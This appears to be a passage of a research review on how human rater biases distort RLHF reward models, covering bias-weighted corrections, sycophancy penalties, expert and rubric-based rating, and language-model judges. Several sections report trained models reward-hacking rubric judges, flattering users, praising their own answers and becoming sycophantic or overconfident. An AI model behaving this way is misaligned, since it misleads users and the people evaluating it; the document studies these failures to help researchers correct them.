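Horter and colleagues leave the scores alone and change how much each choice counts. Developers normally use one value of the rationality parameter β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate D, the probability that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and set

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With the settings for the larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. A choice with β close to zero has almost no effect on the reward model's training.

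Suppose three raters in four choose a biased answer over a correct one. With β fixed at 1, the reward model learns to score the biased answer 1.1 higher, the natural logarithm of 3. If D is 0.5 for the biased choices and 0.3 for the correct ones, the majority's choices have little effect on the fit, and the best-fitting scores put the correct answer ahead by about 2.6.

The researchers tested this on questions that psychologists and others designed to provoke errors. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a woman who cares deeply about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers turned each question into a pair with one correct and one biased answer. They simulated raters by marking the biased answer as preferred a fixed share of the time, usually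 three times out of four.

The table shows how often a tuned model chose the correct answer on 2,900 test questions from the larger dataset, which covers 29 biases. Before tuning, the model was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | Variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On a smaller dataset, with only 21 test questions, the model was right 49% of the time with variable β and about 10% with fixed β. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did not help on either dataset, as expected, since a common value mostly rescales the scores. The benefit also depended on the language model judging the rater's choice as well as the question. Lowering β for every choice on a question likely to cause bias removed the benefit, because it also discarded the choices of raters who had avoided the mistake.

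The researchers used known answers to make the correction as well as to test it. They chose k and θ by how well these values separated correct from biased choices on questions with known answers. For the larger dataset, they also used 20 solved examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judging model tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. For the smaller dataset, they list a value of θ that can be set without known answers, the median of the bias estimates. The median suits data in which every pair contains one biased answer and one correct one, but ordinary preference data isn't balanced this way.

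The method's success closely followed how accurately the judging model identified each bias. For the 21 biases that the model identified more than 85% of the time, variable β raised the tuned model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge's accuracy can't be calculated when raters compare two condolence letters or two opinions on a moral question, because there is no answer key. A language model may also share the raters' weaknesses, as automated judges do when they prefer longer answers.

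Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what people really wanted risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the common answer violates the laws of probability, but it doesn't cover a rater who prefers a gentler tone, because no experiment has shown that preference to be a mistake.

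### Penalising agreement with false claims

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops tuning from making a model endorse false claims more often. When the user's claim is false, they replace the reward with

reward − λ × A

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the claim and 0 if it does not. The required penalty is

λ = (1/η) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(η × reward) over the original model's endorsements, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If endorsements always score 0.5 more than corrections, λ is 0.5 at every η and cancels the advantage exactly. The penalty can also depend on η. In the earlier example with a few exceptionally persuasive agreeing answers, λ is zero at η = 1 and about 0.53 at η = 2.

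This policy stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence, among all policies that endorse the claim no more often than the original model did. The aim is modest, since a model that endorsed a false claim 30% of the time before tuning may continue to do so at the same rate. Because calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. It keeps the average rate of endorsement from rising, but the rate may still rise on some prompts.

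The penalty requires a way to detect endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that tuning may exploit the detector's mistakes. Their penalty is untested, but they cite Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The developer must also know which claims are false. A developer with a reliable list of false claims could reward correct answers directly and would need raters less for those questions. Without such a list, the developer would have to penalise all agreement, including agreement with users who are right. A list of false claims can't help with some prompts. If someone asks whether they were wrong to miss their sister's wedding, the penalty applies only if somebody has already decided that they were wrong.

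### Discarding inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering out non-attitudes by looking for inconsistent scores. This can remove erratic mistakes, such as those caused by carelessness, but it will miss a mistake that a rater makes every time.

Filtering can even strengthen a bias. Suppose two answers are equally good and one is longer. Half the raters always choose the longer answer, and the other half choose at random, so the longer answer wins 75% of the time. When the developer repeats the question, raters in the first group always make the same choice again, while those in the second do so half the time. The longer answer's share rises to 83% if the developer weights raters by this consistency, and to 100% if the developer keeps only the perfectly consistent ones.

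A developer could instead estimate a separate β for each rater, an approach that Horter and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. When the estimates come from the choices alone, the raters who best fit the common scores look the most reliable. If most raters like flattery, the few who resist it will look unreliable, and their choices will get less weight in training the reward model. Questions with known answers could correct this, but they measure reliability only on questions of that kind, and a rater who catches every arithmetic error may still be swayed by an assertive tone.

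### When a correction creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens after a correction successfully removes a bias, such as one towards longer answers. Tuning still favours whatever raises the score, so the model may change in another undesirable way that raises it. They call this reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it by tuning the small Llama 3.2 model mentioned earlier with a recent reward model and a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs for each penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy did not change on multiple-choice questions, but it fell from 56% to 41% on open trivia questions. The model's average stated confidence meanwhile rose from 80% to 84%. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer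 carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

RLHF alone had no such effect, so the length penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues explain that such a penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. Leaving out "I'm not sure" shortens the response and tends to raise its score.

However, confidence rose only slightly, while accuracy fell substantially. A model that writes less may also reason less before it answers, which could lower its accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. Tuning a model on the length penalty alone would help separate these explanations. The demonstration also covers only one small language model and one reward model.

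In the tuning experiment, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave way to users. An increase might have been expected, because Lamparth and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were shorter. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Correcting one feature therefore does not always shift another that is correlated with it.

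Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve to scores and lengths and subtracts it from the scores. Across all the answers to a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 for five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four recent models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before.

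This can happen because the curve is fitted to the answers to all questions together. If answers to questions that call for length also tend to score higher, the curve attributes the difference to length. Subtracting it then penalises the longer of two answers to the same question, even if the reward model had scored them equally. The correction had mixed effects on quality. Length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. A different correction, from *One Bias After Another*, improved results for four of the five reward models.

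Developers often test corrected reward models on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, so the test results are identical even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. The cases differ only in the language model the developer then tunes. In the first case, the correction improves the tuned model without shifting any other unwanted feature. In the second, it improves the model but also shifts another unwanted feature. In the third, it shifts another unwanted feature without improving the model, and in the fourth, it makes the model worse without shifting any other unwanted feature.

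A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart from the answers of models tuned with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the developer can measure the true quality of the answers and has a list of the features that should not matter.

Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others reported better results after tuning or selection but did not track a full set of other features. None measured the tuned model's confidence. The studies provide little evidence about side effects, so these findings don't show that the corrections usually have them.

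Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting models, either by tuning them or by best-of-N selection. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and how much the correction changes the scale of the scores, since the scale also affects tuning. Passing these tests shows only "no substitution within the measured panel", because the bias may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

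### Choosing the standard

When questions have correct answers, researchers can measure how correcting for a bias affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested their correction on film reviews, after altering the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular subject, such as music. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model correctly classified 74% of the reviews that mentioned music. One version of the correction nearly eliminated the association between music and praise, but accuracy fell to 56%. The other version removed less of the association and raised accuracy to 88%. The researchers could tell that the second version was more useful because they knew whether each review was positive.

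No such check exists for much of what raters judge. Suppose someone whose father has died asks whether they could have noticed his illness sooner. One answer comforts them, and the other lists the early symptoms. A developer who suspects that raters overvalue comfort has to decide how much comfort is right before measuring the excess. Fitting a curve to the raters' choices would show how strongly they favour comfort, but not how much of that preference is bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no amount of observed behaviour can supply this normative assumption.

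A developer can reply that many of these decisions are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to repeat itself, confirm a wrong dose of medicine or invent evidence. Developers already make such decisions when they write instructions for raters, without a complete theory of human error. A correction also only has to produce a better model than the uncorrected labels would, even if it doesn't recover anyone's true preferences. The shorter answers that GPT-4 preferred suggest that this is possible.

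The reply is strongest for obvious faults. People who agree that padding is bad may still disagree about whether an answer should have 174 tokens or 254, and anyone correcting for length has to choose an amount. A single correction can also involve both uncontroversial and disputed choices. Wang and colleagues used their method to make a reward model ignore demographic details, then tested the tuned model on decisions such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Few people would defend considering race in that decision, but many disagree about age. On the questions designed to reveal implicit bias, one version of the correction reduced the measured effect of race only from 0.23 to 0.21, while the effect of age fell from 0.26 to 0.04.

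## Does replacing the raters remove the problem?

Developers can also respond to raters' biases by relying less on ordinary raters. They can hire experts, have a program check the answers, write down what a good answer should contain, or let another language model judge by stated principles. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. Even a small contract for such data costs about $500,000, and many new projects use judgements from AI systems instead. Some developers combine these methods. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model partly on rewards that a program could verify and partly on the model's own evaluations of its answers against written criteria.

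### Expert raters

Experts should notice mistakes that other raters miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) compared expert and lay raters on the same answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, answering each post as a friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the user's feelings, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame. Two language models also judged the replies.

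The first three rows of the table give kappa or a similar measure of agreement.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of behaviours marked by both experts that most lay raters also marked | 86% | 67% | 60% |

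The 60% figure comes from 18 of 30 endorsements, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Those 30 were probably clear cases, since both experts had marked them. The lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Yet in the full set of about 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist, according to the two language models. Training a reward model on labels from raters like these would do little to make it penalize endorsement.

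The experts agreed with each other least about endorsement, the behaviour closest to sycophancy. They recorded whether a reply endorsed the user's view, but not whether it should have. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly. They report no expert ratings of helpfulness, so their results don't show that experts' preferences would produce a less sycophantic model.

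*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) made a smaller comparison, using answers about abuse such as stalking someone through their phone. It found no significant difference in lay ratings between the answers that experts had called perfect and the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect by the experts' standard, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

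Experts often disagree when a question has no single correct answer. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), eight raters judged replies that used different strategies from cognitive behavioural therapy, without knowing which strategy each reply used. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of at most 0.12 for any language model. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) asked 16 experts to score business advice and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.16. Most of the scores were near the top of the scale, which tends to lower correlations.

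A language model matched the average of those 16 experts better than the experts matched one another. This is weak evidence that the model is a better judge, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. With a correlation of 0.16 between pairs of experts, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to study, "not just a data-cleaning issue". If two therapists disagree about whether to challenge a client, a developer who hires one of them has taken a side. Using experts as raters can reduce errors that come from ignorance, but the developer's choice of experts still affects the labels wherever their values or training differ.

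### Programs and proofs

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a set of tests on code. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a proof if it is written in a formal language. An assertive tone or a compliment to the user doesn't raise the score in these checks.

Developers can use these checks as rewards or to create preference data. Lambert's textbook describes pairs in which the chosen answer to a mathematics problem is correct and the rejected one is wrong. Another of its examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

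How well a check works depends on what a person decides to test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, they got programs whose faults were harder for raters to find. Rewarding programs that passed every available test made the models more correct, but someone had to write those tests. With a formal proof, someone has to make sure that the theorem states what they meant to prove. The developer also decides which tasks to include, and training on checkable tasks does not settle how a model should comfort someone or how much detail a patient wants.

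### Written rubrics

A rubric extends this approach to open questions by listing what an answer should contain and what it should avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a template with 7 to 20 criteria per question. Desirable items have weights of 1 to 5, while common mistakes, called pitfalls, have weights of −1 or −2. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether each criterion applies, and the reward is

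(weights of desirable items present + weights of pitfalls avoided) / sum of all weights

with the minus signs removed from the pitfalls.

Suppose the rubric for a question about kidney stones gives 5 points for naming the most sensitive scan, 3 for explaining why it works, 2 for mentioning follow-up and 2 for not recommending an unnecessary test. An answer that names the scan and avoids the unnecessary test scores 7 out of 12, or 58%. Adding the explanation and the follow-up raises the score to 100%, even if the new text is three times as long as it needs to be and includes a false statement that the rubric doesn't mention.

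*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn to exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

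To track exploitation, the researchers took the criteria that the judge said the model had just begun to satisfy and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts.

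Training with the stronger judge did not solve the problem of omissions. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

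The weights probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge independently checking whether a claim was true. During training, the model met more of the first kind of criteria and slightly fewer of the second. Some of the criteria for including something concerned safety. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy a criterion such as advising the user to consult a doctor by adding a standard disclaimer.

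The preference for length had therefore returned, although no rater had chosen an answer because it was long. The experiment does not prove that the weights caused this, because the researchers did not train another model with different weights. They also trained only once in each setting, and the panel consisted of language models, which may share faults. But the usual bias towards length does not easily explain why the panel preferred the shorter original answers.

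*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to limit exploitation by randomly omitting some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This doesn't penalise faults missing from the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with a program where possible and a language model otherwise. That should reduce the judge's mistakes, but someone still has to choose and weight the criteria.

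### Language models as judges

A judge can also work from general principles instead of a rubric for each question. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to compare answers. The original version replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness.

Language models often share human raters' weaknesses, such as the preference for longer answers seen on automated leaderboards. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested for this preference with pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good. Every model chose the longer answer significantly more often than the shorter one. According to the literature review in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), model judges favour length more than people do, while fake references and elaborate formatting influence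 both people and models.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the researchers cut an answer short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. When they added filler instead, Claude and GPT-4o marked the padded answer down. These two models could distinguish useful detail from padding, at least when the padding was deliberate.

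There is less evidence on whether model judges prefer a confident tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this preference, even for wrong answers, among the known biases of model judges, but gives no figure for its size. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness in its bias test for judges, which is built from human preference data. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained with such judges can learn to flatter the user, praise their own answers and write too much.

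It is plausible that the judges inherited their preferences from raters, because many of these models learned from human feedback, but none of this evidence establishes it. They may also have picked up the same preferences from ordinary text. In one well-known test, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Some of that agreement could reflect shared biases, so agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is unbiased.

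### When principles reward agreement

Written principles can introduce a bias even without raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by turning values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria. They used a language model to search 3,602 values observed in conversations with AI systems for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, then chose 20 distinct ones from the results.

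Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. The instructions it received did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. Under the supportiveness rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "validate their views" and penalise those that challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value suppressed it by rewarding its opposite, such as honest criticism instead of supportiveness.

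The researchers trained a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt, a judge scored them from 1 to 5 using the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers then tested each copy on 3,328 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement.

Copies trained to follow the selected values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral judge and 36.93% for copies trained to suppress the values. The rubric that emphasised a value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite in all 20 cases, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

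The effect is consistent but small, given that one set of rubrics discouraged correction and the other rewarded it. The researchers also chose the values because they expected them to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as realistic expectations or clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment shows that the wording of a principle can make a model more or less sycophantic, but not how often developers' principles do so by accident.

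### The case for writing principles down

The same rubrics show why explicit principles may be an improvement. Anyone who reads the supportiveness rubric can see that it penalises disagreement and can object, and the developer can rewrite it to reward kindness while still requiring corrections. Preference labels contain no written criteria to object to. Sharma and colleagues had to fit a statistical model to thousands of choices to estimate what raters had rewarded, and even then they could not separate sycophancy from ordinary helpfulness.

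The imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found is another example, because a developer could have counted the criteria before training and noticed that most of the weight rewarded inclusion. Written criteria also make disagreements more specific. Two doctors can argue about whether every answer should recommend seeing a doctor, rather than just giving conflicting labels. The developer can then apply the revised criterion to old answers without hiring raters again.

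These advantages remain even when the criteria come from biased labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a system on human preferences to write rubrics for research reports. A bias toward long reports could reappear in such a rubric as a requirement for comprehensive coverage, but people could at least read the requirement and dispute it.

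However, people cannot tell from the text of a principle how a judge will apply it. Across their main experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues found more than 53,000 cases in which the judge gave credit for a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Even when the principles are explicit, a bias in the judge can therefore go unnoticed unless people also inspect its decisions.

Researchers also disagree about which principles are easiest to write. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that developers should concentrate on prohibitions, because people can check whether an answer contains a factual error or instructions for violence without deciding what the best answer would be. Mahmoud and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that it is easy to list facts an answer should include but much harder to list all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

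Both can be right. "Do not state falsehoods" is a short rule that covers countless possible errors, but a judge still has to recognise each one. Cheng cites a training method that penalised wrong answers to mathematics problems without rewarding correct ones and still matched standard methods. But an answer key identified the wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that errors are easy to identify without one.

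Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence that Constitutional AI made Claude less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But in their tests, Claude 1.3 nearly always backed down when the user challenged it. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not be enough for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would have models continue to learn these from people's preferences.

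## Are rater biases a data-quality fault or the old inference problem?

Textbooks usually present raters' biases as faults in the data that a careful developer can repair. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists common sources of error in preference data and gives remedies for each. The table shows four of them.

| Source of error | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity bias | Longer answers look more helpful | Evaluation that controls for length; separate labels for style |
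| Confidence bias | Raters prefer a fluent wrong answer | Fact-checking; expert raters; answers based on retrieved documents |
| Ambiguity about safety | Being harmless conflicts with being helpful | Specific guidelines; a label for each rule |
| Distribution shift | The tuned model writes unusual answers | Repeated data collection; prompts designed to cause failures |

Bista's chapter is more cautious than the table. Bista warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way mathematical labels are, and that one user may value a detailed answer that another finds too long. The table has no row for this kind of disagreement.

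*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats similar biases as problems to watch for when collecting data. It adds prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much, and says that reducing such biases is the difference between good and great preference data. It considers wordiness and formatting habits relatively easy to detect and reduce in training, but sycophancy harder, because it reflects "issues within humans" that developers often don't think to address in rater instructions.

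Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could deal with within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome.

| Problem | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks would help |
| Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better |
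| Raters do not see all the relevant information | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the model sees |
| Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | People will always be fallible, especially when training exploits their mistakes |
| A reward function cannot easily represent one person's values | Fundamental | Nobody can model every effect of context |

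Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and it depends partly on how one describes a problem. They class sycophancy as tractable when a model panders to raters' opinions and as fundamental when the model misleads raters. They give confident wrong answers as an example of misleading raters, so a bias that Bista would treat with fact-checking and experts falls under a fundamental problem in their scheme.

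They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but when discussing reward models rather than raters. They conclude from it and related work that modelling human irrationality can make rewards harder to learn. The theorem also applies more directly, to the labels themselves.

### One label, three explanations

A rater who chooses the longer of two correct answers to a medical question may value the extra length, may be indifferent to it and choose out of habit, or may dislike long answers but wrongly assume that this one contains something important. Each explanation pairs a different reward with a planner that turns it into the same choice.

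Over many labels, we can write

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = v + b

where v is how much more the rater values the longer answer and b is the effect of bias. If raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, v + b is 0.5.

| Explanation | v | b | Predicted share choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters value the length | 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| Raters are indifferent to length but biased towards it | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
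| Raters prefer the shorter answer but err | −0.3 | 0.8 | 62% |

More labels would give a more precise estimate of the sum of raters' preference for length and their bias toward it, but would not show how to divide the sum between the two. What the developer should do depends on that division. If raters value length, the model should write longer answers. If they are only biased toward it, the model should ignore length. If they prefer brevity despite the bias, the model should write shorter answers.

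Ordinary reward modelling sets b to zero. It gives a higher score to whatever raters choose more often, so it is a noisy version of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a degenerate explanation, in which people are rational and want exactly what they do. A correction that removes all dependence on length sets v to zero instead. Both are normative assumptions, and a developer who leaves the data uncorrected makes the first one implicitly.

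The theorem applies exactly to labels. Each pair of answers is a situation, choosing one is an action, and the rule behind the rater's choices in every possible pair is a policy. The theorem holds for every policy. Raters don't always choose consistently, and Armstrong and Mindermann's setting assumes that a person always does the same thing in the same situation, but the two note that it can also represent behaviour that looks random. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the machine knows every choice the rater would ever make.

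Other parts of their paper apply only loosely here. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not favour a sensible one. Reward models often learn to reward length because it is an easy pattern, but that is an observation about how neural networks learn, and no developer chooses a reward model by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The bound on regret is also a poor guide to the harm, because it allows for any reward, including the exact opposite of what the person wants. A developer who keeps a model close to its starting point, and is unsure only whether an answer should have 150 words or 250, risks much less.

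No experiment can refute the theorem, but experiments could show that it makes little practical difference. Several teams could use different methods to estimate how much of the preference for length in the same labels is bias. One might give raters more time, another might test whether the extra text helps readers solve a problem, and another might ask experts which passages are padding. If all of them put b near 0.4, the assumptions that people already share would be enough to estimate the bias. If the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.8, depending on each team's idea of a good answer, developers would face the same difficulty as the IRL researchers.

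### Raters can answer questions

The main reason to think that rater bias is more manageable than the old inference problem is that developers can change how they collect the data. They can give raters more time, reword the question, repeat it a week later, or add pairs in which one answer is certainly wrong. A machine that infers a driver's goals from a recording has to take the recording as it is.

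Suppose the log-odds of choosing the longer answer are 0.5 when raters are in a hurry and 0.1 when they have unlimited time. If their values are the same in both conditions, hurry adds 0.4 to the log-odds. A developer can learn this without an opinion on how long an answer should be. But to conclude that v is 0.1, the developer must also assume that unhurried raters have no bias.

The assumption that raters judge accurately when they have enough time is often reasonable but sometimes false. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. If raters overlook the same errors whether or not they are hurried, comparing hurried and unhurried ratings will reveal only part of the bias.

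Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar test in their example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker and may want either to win the money or to let him win it. They write that in practice we could find out which by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. They add that people who interpret her behaviour this way are already making a huge number of normative assumptions. A developer who trusts unhurried raters over hurried ones also makes a normative assumption, but it is a modest one that many people who disagree about the ideal length of an answer would accept.

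Asking raters whether length influenced them is less promising. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which trivial changes, such as the order of questions, affected how people assessed their own values, and evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases. A rater who says "I chose it because it was thorough" may be right, but the developer needs other evidence to confirm it.

Another difference is that developers need only the rater's judgement of the answer, which is much narrower than the rater's values. Many raters receive a fixed payment per comparison, which, as Casper and colleagues note, gives them a reason to cut corners. A rater who picks the longer answer without reading either may be rationally trying to finish quickly and get paid. IRL would aim to recover that goal, but knowing it would be useless for training a chatbot.

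Developers can also state the standard in advance. If raters are told to choose the answer a patient could act on most safely, a rater who chooses a more elegant one has made a mistake, even if they prefer it. The developer then decides what counts as an error instead of trying to infer it. Choosing particular raters can serve the same purpose. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, its early model trained with RLHF, partly for their agreement with the researchers' judgements. This brings the researchers' standards into the data, where they look like the raters' preferences.

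Raters may still read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each could answer a repeated question the same way every time, so checking for consistency would not reveal the difference. If raters disagree because they value different things, the developer might tailor the model to individual users, but if they understood the question differently, the developer should first improve the question. Telling these cases apart requires methods such as interviewing raters or checking whether different groups use the criterion in the same way.

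### Can a better noise model absorb the bias?

Another defence of the data-quality view, set out by Ghafouri and colleagues, is that existing statistical tools can represent whatever patterns raters' inconsistencies show. Researchers can add parameters for each rater or effects for each item to the Bradley–Terry model, or borrow other methods from research on learning with noisy labels. On this view, ordinary Bradley–Terry may be too simple, but the remedy would be a richer model of the same kind.

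Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these extensions are available but object that different failures need different treatment. A score from someone with no opinion should have little or no weight. A score from someone whose opinion depends on the wording contains some information if the developer accounts for the wording. They argue that treating both as points on one noise distribution loses this distinction. They add that a standard noise model is badly suited to their finding that inconsistent raters judge prompts less harmful, though that finding has other possible explanations.

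The objection is less decisive than it sounds, because a statistical model could sort labels into several types and give each type its own weight. The more serious difficulty is that the model would have to learn the types from the choices. Suppose it includes a separate length effect for each rater, and estimates 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. It might predict both raters very well, but the estimates would not show whether Ana appreciates detail or is easily impressed by it. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2016 proof that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context.

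Casper and colleagues propose a fuller description of feedback. In the usual formula, a label depends on the rater, the answer and random noise, while in theirs it depends on which person gives the feedback, what that person can see and the context in which they judge. Such a model could represent tiredness, the wording of the instructions, or a badly placed camera that makes a robot's hand look as if it has grasped a ball when it hasn't. However flexible the mathematics, researchers could fit the model only by running experiments that record and vary the context.

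The case for treating rater bias as a data problem would be much weaker if different improvements in rating conditions shifted raters' preferences in different directions. For example, more time might reduce the preference for long answers while more expertise increased it, and rewording the question might reverse it. The developer would then have to decide which condition revealed the raters' real judgement, and could not use their choices to do so.

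### When there may be nothing to recover

Splitting a choice into v and b assumes that v exists. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this for many questions about values, where raters may construct a preference as they answer. The political scientist John Zaller described political opinions similarly. People have many considerations in mind, some of which conflict, and they answer from those that are prominent at the time. If they are asked again in another context, a different set may come to mind.

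Suppose a rater who sees two answers side by side prefers the longer one because it covers more. When the same rater scores them separately, the shorter one does better because it is easier to read. Coverage and ease are both good reasons. Neither format is the natural one, so a developer has no more evidence for calling the first result biased and the second genuine than for the reverse. The rater may have a different v in each format, with no single v that both formats measure.

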